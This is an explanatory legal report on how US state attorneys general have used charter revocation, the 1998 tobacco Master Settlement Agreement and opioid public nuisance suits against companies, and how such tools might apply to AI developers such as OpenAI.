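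The company argued that its shareholders had signed the agreement as individuals, so the corporation itself had done nothing wrong. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected this in *State v. Standard Oil Co.*, decided in March 1892. It held that the agreement was the company's own act, because the signatures had placed the company under the trustees' control, and that the trust's aim was a virtual monopoly, contrary to Ohio policy. But Ohio law required the state to sue for forfeiture within five years of the act, and the agreement dated from 1882. The deadline applied even though the state had only recently learned of the agreement. The company kept its charter and lost only the right to take part in the trust.

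The trustees promised to wind up the trust but moved slowly. By Tarbell's account, owners had not exchanged 477,881 of the trust's 972,500 certificates a year later, and the number was the same three years after that. Dividends continued as before. Monnett brought contempt proceedings in 1897 and sued to oust four of the group's companies, but the cases lapsed when his term ended. The group then moved its business into Standard Oil of New Jersey, under that state's looser law, according to Tarbell's final chapter, *Conclusion*, reproduced by PageTutor. That company stayed intact until a federal antitrust case broke it up, in a judgment the US Supreme Court upheld in 1911, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*.

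States achieved little more when they won outright. New York's highest court approved the dissolution of a member of the Sugar Trust in 1890, and within months the trust had regrouped as a New Jersey corporation. In 1895, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a ruling that stripped the Whiskey Trust of its corporate rights (*Distilling & Cattle Feeding Co. v. People ex rel. Moloney*), but a new company took over its distilleries.

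### Unocal, the tobacco groups and the NRA

In September 1998 a coalition led by the National Lawyers Guild, a left-wing legal association, filed the most ambitious modern petition, asking California's AG, Dan Lungren, to dissolve the Union Oil Company of California, part of the oil group Unocal. The petition, more than a hundred pages long, alleged a long record of pollution and workplace safety violations, and complicity in forced labour on a gas pipeline in Burma. Lungren's office rejected it within days, and a second attempt under his successor also failed. No judge considered the evidence, because the petitioners needed the AG to sue.

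New York's AG, Dennis Vacco, got further that same year with two smaller targets, the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, both New York nonprofits funded by cigarette makers. Vacco asked a court to dissolve them, alleging that the industry had used them to mislead the public about smoking. The cigarette makers agreed to shut both down as part of the national tobacco settlement of November 1998, which also set rules for any new trade association they formed. Those rules addressed a weakness of the old trust cases, in which the owners could start again. The manufacturers could close the two groups without disrupting their cigarette business, since neither group made or sold cigarettes.

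The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group chartered in New York in 1871, fought an attempt to dissolve it. Letitia James, New York's AG, sued for dissolution in August 2020, alleging that the NRA's leaders had spent its money on themselves. In January 2021 the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would reincorporate there. A federal bankruptcy judge dismissed the case that May, finding that the NRA had filed to gain an advantage over James and not for a genuine bankruptcy purpose.

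In March 2022 New York judge Joel Cohen dismissed James's dissolution claims. He reasoned that dissolution required harm to the public, and the alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the NRA, its members and its donors. Closing the group could also have interfered with its members' freedom of speech and assembly. The other claims went to trial. In February 2024 a jury found that the former chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, had cost the NRA millions of dollars, and that the group had mismanaged charitable assets. Cohen later barred LaPierre from paid work for the NRA for ten years.

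An AG suing an AI developer might more easily prove public harm if the case concerned injured users or a dangerous release. But the AG would still need to prove persistent illegality, and a company can cause a lot of harm without breaking any law that existed at the time.

### Public Citizen's letters about OpenAI

Public Citizen wrote to California's AG four times in 2024, arguing that OpenAI was no longer operating as a nonprofit. On December 17 it also wrote to Delaware's AG, citing section 284. That letter, *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, concerned the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., not the company that builds ChatGPT. Public Citizen wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its assets, which it valued at $30 billion or more, given to an independent charity.

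The alleged misuse was that the business had taken control of the charity that was supposed to control it. Public Citizen's main evidence was the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, after which the directors who had tried to remove him lost their seats and Microsoft gained an observer on the board. Public Citizen also cited the departure of safety leaders and the hurried launch of a human-sounding voice mode. In September 2025 it repeated the request, adding that OpenAI had lobbied for federal law to override state AI rules. It asked the AGs to direct the planned $100 billion stake to independent charities if they wouldn't dissolve the nonprofit.

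The Decimo Club decision is probably the best precedent for this argument, since that court also revoked a nonprofit's charter because of a for-profit venture it was tied to. But the Decimo Club was making money for its own members, and OpenAI's nonprofit has no members. Its for-profit arm was also public knowledge from 2019, and OpenAI has always said the business exists to fund the mission. In May 2025, OpenAI responded to a different group's petition by telling California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

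In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California chose to keep OpenAI's nonprofit and negotiated to preserve its control of the company. That makes it harder for Delaware to argue that the nonprofit should lose its charter over the same events. New evidence could change this, such as proof that the nonprofit's safety committee knowingly ignored a serious danger.

Dissolving the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would leave OpenAI's models, staff and contracts where they are, under a new controlling shareholder. Charity law would require the Foundation's property to go to a similar charitable purpose, so another charity could receive its 26% stake and the special shares that appoint the company's directors. An attorney general who wanted to change who controls the company could seek that more directly by asking a court to replace the Foundation's directors.

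### If a court revoked a developer's charter

Revoking the charter of an operating company such as OpenAI Group or Anthropic would be far more disruptive. Under section 284 the Court of Chancery can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the company's property, to wind up its affairs. Under the Delaware Code, a dissolved corporation continues to exist for at least three years so that it can sell its assets, pay its debts and finish its lawsuits, but it can't carry on its old business during that time. A receiver would probably still ask to keep a chatbot running until a sale, because the business would lose much of its value if customers left.

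The most sensitive asset would be the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. They are computer files, so a receiver could sell them and would normally look for a good price. Section 284 lets the court make "just and equitable" orders about the company's assets, which might include limits on who could buy the weights, but it doesn't require anyone to delete a dangerous model. It mentions only the rights of stockholders and creditors, so an attorney general who wanted the weights destroyed would have a stronger case under a different law. The receiver would also have to prevent theft of the weights at a time when many security staff might be leaving.

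Other employees could leave too. Almost no noncompete agreements are enforceable in California, so researchers could join a rival immediately, as long as they took no trade secrets.

The company would pay its creditors before its investors. The creditors would include data centre owners, whose contracts can run for many years, and users suing the company. Under one procedure in the code, the company must offer security for contract claims that depend on future events and set money aside for unknown claims likely to arise within five years, a period that the court can extend to ten. Shareholders receive whatever is left. If the company was solvent, that might be a great deal, so revocation would be an expensive forced sale rather than a confiscation.

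The buyer could be a new corporation in Texas or Nevada with many of the same investors, since section 284 does not forbid this. The court could reject such a buyer or attach conditions to the sale, but Delaware's AG would then have to enforce those conditions against a company that Delaware no longer chartered. In OpenAI's case, the public could end up worse off, because the 2025 rule against weighing profit in safety decisions would not bind a buyer unless the court required it to.

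### Lesser remedies and the value of the threat

Judges look for narrower remedies partly because revoking a charter would hurt employees, customers and small investors for decisions they didn't make, and partly because an order against the illegal conduct itself usually does more to stop it. The Ohio court banned Standard Oil's trust agreement, and the Delaware court banned the Wilmington club's late-night sales. New York's attorney general asked for Donald Trump's companies in the state to be dissolved after a court found that they had committed fraud. The judge refused in February 2024 because there was little risk of future fraud, according to H2O's summary of the ruling. He had kept the companies under an independent monitor.

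A revocation suit could still be useful for getting one of these narrower orders. The 1958 ruling lets Delaware's judges stop specific illegal conduct while a section 284 case continues. If a developer kept releasing models in violation of a safety statute, the AG could ask the court to halt those releases immediately and decide on the charter later. The AG would need strong evidence that the violations were continuing, since the segregationist group escaped an order partly because its boycott was over.

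Threatening revocation can give a state some bargaining power even when the revocation itself is unlikely to succeed. A company that needs to borrow or raise billions of dollars doesn't want to tell investors that its home state is trying to dissolve it. But its lawyers would know the precedents, and they would know that Delaware earns a large part of its budget from the companies it charters and might hesitate to frighten the others. The threat would be most credible against a developer that had been convicted of serious crimes or had defied court orders, but by then an AG would usually have other ways to force a settlement.

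### Cancelling an out-of-state company's registration

A corporation that does local business outside its home state normally has to register there. Some states allow their attorney general to ask a court to cancel the registration of a company that breaks the law. This is much weaker than revoking a charter, because the company continues to exist and keeps all its property, including its models. But it may have to close its local offices and may lose the right to sue in that state's courts.

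Cancellation would not necessarily keep a chatbot out of the state. In *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that Mississippi could not close its courts to an unregistered Tennessee company whose business there was part of interstate commerce. An AI company that serves customers over the internet, with no local staff or property, could make a similar argument. California would have a stronger case against a developer headquartered there, but would put its own residents' jobs at risk.

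Texas cancelled the permit of the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, a Missouri corporation affiliated with Standard Oil, for antitrust violations, and the US Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in 1900. The owners dissolved the company, formed another in Missouri with the same name, and obtained a new Texas permit that year. Texas sued the new company, and in 1909 the Supreme Court upheld its removal from the state and a fine of more than $1.6 million.

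## The tobacco lawsuits and the 1998 settlement

States won much more by suing the cigarette industry for money than they had by attacking corporate charters. Between 1994 and 1998, more than 40 states sued, mainly to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, and in November 1998 most of them settled together in the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA). The companies had paid $176.4 billion under it by April 2026, according to NAAG's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21, 2026* (2026). AGs who sue technology companies often cite these cases as a model, but the states never won a verdict, and courts disagreed about whether their main legal theory was sound.

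### Why smokers had lost

Smokers and their families brought roughly 800 claims against cigarette makers between 1954 and 1994, and the companies paid no damages in any of them. The companies' lawyers told juries that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it, an argument that grew stronger in 1966, when federal law began requiring a health warning on every pack. The companies also refused to settle, and made each case so expensive that few plaintiffs could afford to continue.

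Rose Cipollone of New Jersey smoked for about 40 years and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000 in a suit against tobacco companies, the first award of its kind, but also held her 80% responsible for her illness. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the US Supreme Court let part of the case continue but held that federal labelling law preempted other claims. The family dropped the case rather than pay for a second trial.

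### What Mississippi changed

In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, sued the tobacco companies for the state's own losses. Mississippi had to pay part of smokers' hospital bills through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which state and federal governments fund jointly. The state owed its share even if the smokers had been careless, and the companies could not argue that the state had chosen the risk. Moore claimed unjust enrichment, arguing that the companies had kept their profits while taxpayers covered the damage, and he also alleged a public nuisance. He filed in a chancery court, where a judge decides without a jury.

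Suing for a whole programme's costs also changed what the state had to prove. It could use population statistics to estimate how much of its Medicaid spending came from smoking, whereas a smoker has to show that cigarettes caused one particular cancer. In 1994, Florida's legislature passed a law that allowed this statistical proof and removed the defence that smokers had accepted the risk. The state's Supreme Court upheld most of the law in 1996.

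The companies replied that the state's loss was too indirect because it resulted from other people's illnesses. Iowa's Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1998 and upheld the dismissal of that state's main claims for repayment. Some economists, including Kip Viscusi, also calculated that states gained financially from smoking, because smokers paid cigarette taxes and died before collecting many years of pensions and nursing care. The states answered that a defendant should get no credit for the deaths it caused. They also relied increasingly on other laws. The recitals in the California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement* refer to claims under consumer protection and antitrust statutes, which target a company's own conduct and don't depend on who paid the medical bills.

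Moore's office could not pay for the case alone, so he hired Richard Scruggs, a law school friend who had grown rich from asbestos cases, and other trial lawyers on contingency. Other states copied the arrangement. In the *Texas Fee Payment Agreement* (1998), the cigarette companies agreed to pay that state's private lawyers themselves, and arbitrators later set the fee at $3.3 billion.

### The documents

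In April 1994 the heads of the largest cigarette companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers published leaked documents from one of those companies, Brown & Williamson, including one from 1963 in which its top lawyer called nicotine an addictive drug. Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, broke with the rest in 1996 by settling with several states. The next year it settled with more, admitted that smoking was addictive and handed over documents.

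Minnesota took its case further than any other state. Its AG, Hubert Humphrey III, sued in August 1994 together with the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, and his lawyers spent years forcing the companies to produce about 35 million pages of documents. The judge also ordered the release of thousands of papers that the companies had tried to keep secret by claiming they were legal advice. Some of the documents were about teenagers, including a 1974 presentation in which R.J. Reynolds's marketing staff treated people aged 14 to 24 as the future of the cigarette business. The case went to trial in January 1998 and settled in May, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating.

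These documents weakened the companies' argument that smoking was a free choice. A jury might blame smokers for ignoring a warning, but it would be less forgiving of a company that had studied addiction while publicly denying it. The documents also exposed the companies to fraud claims, which a state could bring without relying on the untested Medicaid theory.

### The deal that needed Congress

On June 20, 1997, the state attorneys general and the companies announced a national settlement worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. The Food and Drug Administration would have gained authority over nicotine, and the companies would have gained protection from class actions and from punitive damages for their past conduct. States could grant neither, so the deal depended on an act of Congress. Senators raised the price to about $516 billion and removed much of the legal protection, and the companies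 withdrew their support. The bill died in the Senate in June 1998. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* attributes the defeat to escalating demands for money.

Four states whose trials were close settled before the MSA. Mississippi settled in July 1997 for about $3.4 billion over 25 years, Florida in August for $11.3 billion, Texas in January 1998 for $15.3 billion and Minnesota that May for $6.1 billion. These states remain outside the MSA and receive their payments separately. In 2024 Florida received $352.2 million and Minnesota $165.1 million, according to KFF's *Actual Tobacco Settlement Payments Received by the States (in millions)*.

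The remaining states then negotiated a smaller deal that Congress did not have to approve. It gave the companies no protection from individual smokers' lawsuits and gave the federal government no new powers. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

### What the Master Settlement Agreement requires

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the agreement on November 23, 1998, with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Smaller manufacturers joined later, and by October 2018 the agreement bound more than 50 companies, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019).

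The companies agreed to pay about $12.7 billion in five initial instalments, and then a further sum every April forever. R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), the company's online copy of the contract, sets that annual sum at $4.5 billion in 2000, rising in steps to $9 billion from 2018, before adjustments. The often-quoted total of about $206 billion over the first 25 years adds up the scheduled amounts through 2025 without allowing for inflation or falling sales. The states had received about $171 billion by then.

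The companies may not aim their marketing at people under 18 or use cartoons in it. They had to take down their billboards and public transport advertisements, and stop paying for cigarettes to appear in films. They may not sell clothing with a cigarette brand on it or put a brand's name on a stadium. Each company may sponsor only one event or series a year under a brand name, and it can't be a concert or a football game. States probably could not have imposed all of these limits by law, but companies can agree to them in a contract. In 2001, the US Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts regulations restricting outdoor tobacco advertising, partly because federal law preempted them and partly on free speech grounds.

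Each company also had to put the documents from the lawsuits on a public website with a searchable index and give the AGs an electronic copy. The University of California, San Francisco now runs an archive of more than 19 million tobacco industry documents, many of them public because of the settlements. The companies also closed the industry's lobbying and research bodies.

In return, the states gave up every claim over the companies' past conduct relating to tobacco. For future conduct, they gave up only claims for money arising from people's use of tobacco or exposure to it, so an AG can still seek a court order against new wrongdoing. The states also released the claims of their cities and counties, as far as they legally could. Smokers kept the right to sue over their own injuries.

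Courts in each state enforce the terms through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The decree states that the court "has made no determination of any violation of law". For seven years, an AG with reasonable cause to suspect a breach could inspect a company's records and interview its staff on ten business days' notice. Penalties for a breach apply only to the company, not to its executives.

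### One year's payment, worked through

The payment rises with inflation and falls with cigarette sales. Ignoring smaller corrections, the formula is:

Payment = B × (1 + i) × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − V ÷ V₀)] × (1 − s)

B is the base amount, and i is the cumulative inflation adjustment, which grows each year by 3% or the rise in consumer prices, whichever is larger. V is the number of cigarettes the original companies shipped in the previous year, V₀ is the fixed starting figure of 475.656 billion, and s is a reduction that accounts for the four states with their own settlements. This form of the volume adjustment applies when V is below V₀, as it has been every year since the settlement.

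For the April 2026 payment, the inflation figure comes from NAAG's *Calculation of Inflation Adjustment Under MSA Exhibit C* (2026) and the sales figure from NAAG's *MSAI Shipments and Total Market 1999 2025* (2026).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base amount | Fixed since 2018 | $9.00 billion |
| Add inflation of 144.397% | $9.00 billion × 2.44397 | $22.00 billion |
| Find the fall in sales | 1 − (109.855 ÷ 475.656) | 76.9% |
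| Subtract 98% of that fall | $22.00 billion × (1 − 0.7537) | $5.42 billion |
| Subtract 11.0667% for the four earlier states | $5.42 billion × 0.88933 | $4.82 billion |

The states received $5.07 billion, about $255 million more than this amount. The contract adds money when the original companies' profits from American cigarettes exceed an inflation-adjusted 1996 level, and smaller manufacturers also pay. Deductions connected with rivals' sales reduce the total.

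Falling sales reduced the payment by about three-quarters. In 1999 North Dakota's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, told legislators that Philip Morris's controller had predicted a 30% fall in the market over ten years, according to a North Dakota Legislative Assembly transcript. The original companies' shipments fell by 34% between 1999 and 2009, close to the forecast. In 2025 they were 73% below their 1999 level.

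### Laws against undercutting

A manufacturer that hadn't signed owed the states nothing and could have sold cheaper cigarettes, so the four original companies demanded protection. If the signatories' market share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, each further point lost reduces the annual payment by 3%, so a seven-point fall would reduce it by 15%. The rate changes for reductions beyond half the payment. The reduction applies only if independent economists find that the settlement contributed significantly to the loss.

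A state can avoid its share of the payment reduction by passing and diligently enforcing a law that removes the price advantage of manufacturers outside the settlement. The standard version makes each of these manufacturers pay a set amount per cigarette into an escrow account, where the money is held for 25 years in case the state wins a judgment against that company. The CNMI Office of the Attorney General's *Escrow Agreement* (2019), a form used by the Northern Mariana Islands, requires the deposit by April 15 of the year after the sales. A state that fails to enforce its law can lose a whole year's payment, because it also takes on the reductions that other states have avoided.

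This arrangement caused the longest disputes under the agreement. Dohrman's *2026 Tobacco MSA Forecast* (2026) explains that economists have found a loss of market share in every year. The companies used to withhold money until arbitrators decided whether each state had enforced its law. Preparations for the arbitration over 2003 began in 2006, and the arbitration ended in 2013. Many states have since compromised. Colorado now lets the companies keep 25% of the disputed amount, which cost the state $6.1 million in 2025.

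### Prices and smoking

Cigarette makers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day they signed the settlement. In Minnesota, which had reached its own settlement the year before, average retail prices rose by 76 cents in 1999, according to *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases*. The study estimated the health effects of higher prices with a simulation that took the link between price and smoking from earlier research, so it is better evidence of the price rise than of its effect.

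The share of American adults who smoked fell from 23.2% in 2000 to 11.5% in 2021, according to *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections*. But the rate had been falling since the 1960s, and many other policies changed after 1998. *Exploring Impacts of Taxes and Hospitality Bans on Cigarette Prices*, which used prices recorded in shops, found that the average price of a pack rose from $4.46 in 2001 to $6.15 in 2011, in 2010 dollars. Over the same period, the federal cigarette tax more than doubled, and the share of shops in areas that banned smoking in bars and restaurants rose from 1% to 46%.

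A rough calculation suggests that the settlement's price rise could explain only a small part of the fall in smoking. *The association between smoking behaviors and prices and taxes per cigarette pack*, a statistical analysis covering 2000 to 2019, linked each $1 increase in price to a fall of 0.52 percentage points in the smoking rate. At that rate, a nationwide price rise equal to Minnesota's 76 cents would account for about 0.4 points of the nearly 12-point fall. Young adults responded more strongly than other age groups, so the effect on people deciding whether to start may have been larger. The estimate is a correlation based on data from after the settlement, and it leaves out any effect of the advertising limits.

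Teenage smoking fell faster, from 36% of high school students in 1997 to fewer than 4% in 2021, according to the government's national school survey. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* credits the settlement with reducing young people's exposure to marketing and paying for anti-smoking campaigns, but notes that other policies began in the same period. The companies' marketing spending still more than doubled, from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.2 billion in 2003, according to the Federal Trade Commission, with most of the later spending going to price discounts.

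### Where the money went

The MSA doesn't specify how states must spend their payments. In the 2026 fiscal year, states budgeted 3.4% of their $21.7 billion in settlement and tobacco tax revenue for preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. The group's *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* puts the amount at $728.6 million, less than the 2002 figure of $749.7 million even before adjusting for inflation. New York received $582.8 million from the settlement in 2025 and spent $39.2 million on prevention, according to the group's *Actual Annual Tobacco Settlement Payments Received by the States, 1998-2025*.

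Some of the settlement money not spent on smoking prevention still went to health. Colorado gives 28.7% of its payment to nurses who visit new mothers and 18% to children's health insurance. It pays for smoking prevention out of tobacco taxes instead (Shen, *Staff Figure Setting FY 2026-27 Tobacco Revenue*, 2026). Since the lawsuits sought repayment of medical costs that taxpayers had already paid, a state could reasonably put the money into its general budget. That is harder to reconcile with the MSA's recitals, in which the states described reducing youth smoking as a central purpose.

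### Criticisms of the settlement

Smokers, many of them poor, paid most of the settlement's cost through higher cigarette prices. Under the 2026 formula, each extra pack the original companies sold added about 81 cents to what they owed, so the settlement works much like a sales tax that no legislature voted for. Public health advocates generally welcomed the higher prices because they discourage smoking. Discouraging smoking is a good reason to tax cigarettes, but it doesn't address the complaint that shareholders and executives faced too little penalty.

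The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment. More than thirty AGs supported its request for a smaller bond. Many states have also sold bonds backed by future settlement payments. Octus' *Smoke Signals From Buckeye Tobacco April Payment Underscore Sectorwide Scarcity* reported in April 2026 that Ohio's tobacco bond authority had drawn on its reserves to pay investors. Yet this dependence hasn't stopped states from acting against smoking. Colorado has borrowed against its payments for years, but in 2020 its voters approved raising the cigarette tax from 84 cents a pack to $2.24 by 2024.

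Cigarette wholesalers complained that the settlement protected the largest companies from competition. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that they had described a plausible antitrust violation, but dismissed their case because companies are immune when they negotiate with governments over public policy. The escrow laws made it harder to sell cheap cigarettes, but the original companies' share of the market still fell from about 93% in 1999 to 69% in 2025, judging by NAAG's shipment figures. Without those laws, cheap brands might have gained market share faster, and the price rise that discouraged smoking would have been smaller.

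### Would the same approach work against AI companies?

An attorney general suing an AI developer would struggle to attribute state spending to its products the way states attributed Medicaid costs to smoking. By 1994, scientists had spent four decades measuring how smoking causes particular diseases, and states had records of what each treatment cost. There is no comparable research on how much of a state's spending on psychiatric care or policing results from chatbots. The cost of a single event, such as a cyberattack on state agencies by an AI system, would be easier to calculate. Consumer protection statutes avoid much of the problem because courts can set penalties by counting violations instead of measuring the state's losses.

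Damaging documents are more likely to turn up. The 42-state coalition has already demanded OpenAI's internal records, and Elon Musk's lawsuit made Greg Brockman's private notes public. But the cigarette companies publicly denied what their scientists had told them. The leading AI developers talk openly about the dangers of their technology, so it would be difficult to show that they had hidden the general risk. An AG would do better with evidence that contradicted a specific assurance, such as a claim that a product was safe for children.

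The AI industry most closely resembles the tobacco industry in having few leading companies. A handful of American developers could negotiate a settlement together, as the four cigarette makers did. States would find it much harder than with tobacco to keep outsiders from undercutting the companies that signed. Cigarettes reach shops through licensed distributors, so a state can count them and charge for each one. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model and run it privately, and a settlement that raised the signatories' prices could push users towards such models.

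The cigarette makers couldn't give up the smokers in 46 states, and AI developers would find it just as hard to give up customers in that many states. A developer might be willing to withdraw a product from one small state, so mainly large coalitions of states have this leverage. The tobacco payment formula, however, would work poorly for AI. Every cigarette does some harm, so a charge on each one roughly targets the harm. A charge on each use of a chatbot would be the same for homework help as for a dangerous request, so it would give the developer no reason to make its models safer.

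## The opioid lawsuits and the limits of public nuisance

In 1994, Mississippi's attorney general accused cigarette makers of creating a public nuisance, but the industry settled before higher courts had said much about the theory. Two decades later, public nuisance became the main claim in thousands of lawsuits over opioids, addictive painkillers such as oxycodone and hydrocodone. Courts disagreed about whether selling a legal product can be a public nuisance at all. The companies still agreed to pay more than $50 billion, mostly without a final judgment against them.

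### Why governments chose public nuisance

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone pill, in 1996 and told doctors that it carried little risk of addiction. Other manufacturers also promoted opioids for long-term pain, and prescriptions rose sharply. Governments eventually sued companies throughout the supply chain, accusing manufacturers of misleading doctors, distributors of shipping suspiciously large orders, and pharmacies of filling prescriptions they should have questioned. They also pursued the consulting firm McKinsey, which agreed in 2021 to pay $573 million to 47 states, the District of Columbia and five territories over its advice on selling opioids.

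State attorneys general mostly sued in their own states' courts. Counties and cities brought separate cases, partly because states had controlled the tobacco settlement money and spent little of it on reducing smoking. A panel of federal judges sent the local governments' federal cases to Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland, who eventually had more than 3,000 cases.

As in the tobacco cases, governments wanted to avoid proving what had caused each person's injury. In a public nuisance case, the government has to prove that the company helped cause a harm to the whole community, but it doesn't have to trace any one overdose to the company. It can also seek help for people who never took the drug. In *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated this as a basic difference between public nuisance and product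 liability.

The remedy was just as attractive because abatement money, unlike damages for past losses, can cover the future cost of treating addiction. In the Huntington case, an epidemiologist drew up a 15-year, $2.5 billion plan for prevention, treatment and recovery.

Critics thought this made the theory too powerful. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, objected to using it to drive settlements over matters as different as climate change and car thefts. A more substantial objection is that product liability law already covers dangerous products, and usually requires proof of a defect and of injury to a particular person. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, calls public nuisance "an inapt vehicle" for harm from products. Most trial judges let the opioid claims go ahead anyway, according to the Food and Drug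 Law Institute's commentary *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*.

### Defeats in Oklahoma and California

Oklahoma sued three groups of manufacturers in 2017. Purdue and Teva settled, and Johnson & Johnson went to a 33-day trial in which public nuisance was the only claim. The judge ordered it to pay $572 million for one year of the state's abatement plan, then found a calculation error and cut the sum to $465 million, as Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Sets Aside $465 Million Public Nuisance Opioid Verdict* (2021) recounts.

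The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment that November in *State of Oklahoma ex rel. Mike Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). The majority noted that for a century Oklahoma courts had limited public nuisance to crimes and to harm that damaged property or made it uninhabitable. It gave three reasons for not extending the law to drug makers. Selling a product rarely violates a right that the public shares, a manufacturer doesn't usually control a product after selling it, and a manufacturer might otherwise remain liable forever. The vote was 5–1. The dissenting judge, James Edmondson, thought the majority had read the state's nuisance statute too narrowly, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021).

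Rhode Island's Supreme Court had already relied on lack of control in 2008, when it threw out the state's case against makers of lead pigment. The companies had sold the pigment decades earlier, so they no longer controlled it when it was poisoning children in old houses and had no power to remove it.

Eight days before the Oklahoma ruling, a California judge rejected a claim by three counties and the city of Oakland for up to $50 billion from Johnson & Johnson and three other manufacturers. California law was more favourable to the governments than Oklahoma's. In 2017 a state appeals court had held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. But the opioid case failed on causation. Judge Peter Wilson found no evidence that false marketing had led to medically inappropriate prescriptions, rather than appropriate ones that also carried risks.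 A rise in total prescriptions wasn't enough, because federal and state policy had encouraged doctors to treat pain.

### The pharmacy cases in Ohio and San Francisco

Lake and Trumbull counties in Ohio did better in front of a jury, which found in November 2021 that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had contributed to a public nuisance. Judge Polster ordered the pharmacies to pay $650 million towards abatement. On appeal, the companies argued that Ohio's legislature had abolished this kind of claim when it amended the state's product liability statute in 2005 and 2007. A federal appeals court asked Ohio's highest court to decide whether it had.

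In *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024), the Ohio Supreme Court sided with the pharmacies, holding that the statute had abolished every judge-made public nuisance claim arising from the sale of a product, including claims that seek only abatement. Court News Ohio explained that the counties could sue only under the statute's own rules. The decision removed the legal basis for the $650 million award, and the counties' lawyer called it "devastating", according to ABC News' *Ohio Supreme Court sides with pharmacies in appeal*. The ruling depended on the wording of Ohio's statute, so it has little force in states without a similar one.

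San Francisco had won a comparable case against Walgreens in August 2022. A federal judge found that the chain's pharmacists had filled many suspicious prescriptions without properly checking them, which had contributed substantially to the city's opioid epidemic. Walgreens settled the following year for $230 million. The judge focused on what the pharmacies had failed to do when customers presented prescriptions, while the pharmacies still controlled the pills.

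### Huntington's case against the distributors

In 2017, Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County sued the three largest American opioid distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson. More than a tenth of the area's nearly 150,000 residents were or had been addicted to opioids. Opioid overdoses killed 1,002 people in the county between 2001 and 2018.

Federal drug law requires distributors to look for suspicious orders, meaning those of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration. The distributors set a monthly limit for each pharmacy and reviewed orders that exceeded it. AmerisourceBergen set the limit at three times a pharmacy's recent monthly average, so a pharmacy could triple its orders without triggering a review. The distributors often raised the limit when a pharmacy came close to it. Between 2007 and 2011,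 AmerisourceBergen recorded 775 orders above the limit from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 as suspicious.

Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors in 2022 after hearing 70 witnesses. He held that West Virginia's public nuisance law covered only interference with public property and resources, and warned that extending it to products would "invite litigation against any product with a known risk of harm". He also found that the distributors had substantially complied with federal law. He concluded that decisions by doctors, pharmacists and people who diverted pills to illegal use broke the causal link between the shipments and the epidemic. He thought that even if the local governments had proved their case, a court could only restrict the companies' conduct, not make them fund treatment.

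The Fourth Circuit first asked West Virginia's highest court whether public nuisance covered the distribution of opioids. That court declined to answer because the parties still disputed the facts. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit overturned Faber's judgment. It predicted that West Virginia would allow such a claim because the state defines public nuisance broadly and its highest court had never excluded products. It also held that abatement can include money to repair the harm.

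The appeals court's treatment of federal drug law may have the widest application. Faber had assumed that distributors only needed to avoid pharmacies that were practically part of the illegal market. The Fourth Circuit held that they had to examine each order. This matters because, under West Virginia law, a government can prove that conduct is unreasonable by showing that it broke the law. If the conduct was lawful, a judge has to weigh its usefulness against the harm, and supplying medicine is plainly useful.

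Huntington and Cabell County still haven't won, because the Fourth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the distributors had acted unreasonably and caused the harm. The two sides then disagreed about how much of Faber's decision remained valid. In January 2026 the distributors argued that his factual findings still stood, according to *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's. In March, each side told the trial court that the other had misunderstood the appeals ruling (Mealey's, *Parties Say Other Side In Public Nuisance Opioid Case Gets 4th Circuit Opinion Wrong*, 2026). West Virginia's highest court could also reject the Fourth Circuit's prediction in a later case.

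| Case | Defendants | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, 2021 | Johnson & Johnson | Supreme Court reversed a $465 million judgment | Nuisance law does not cover making and selling drugs; no control after sale |
| California counties and Oakland, 2021 | Four manufacturers | Governments lost at trial | No proof that false marketing led to inappropriate prescriptions |
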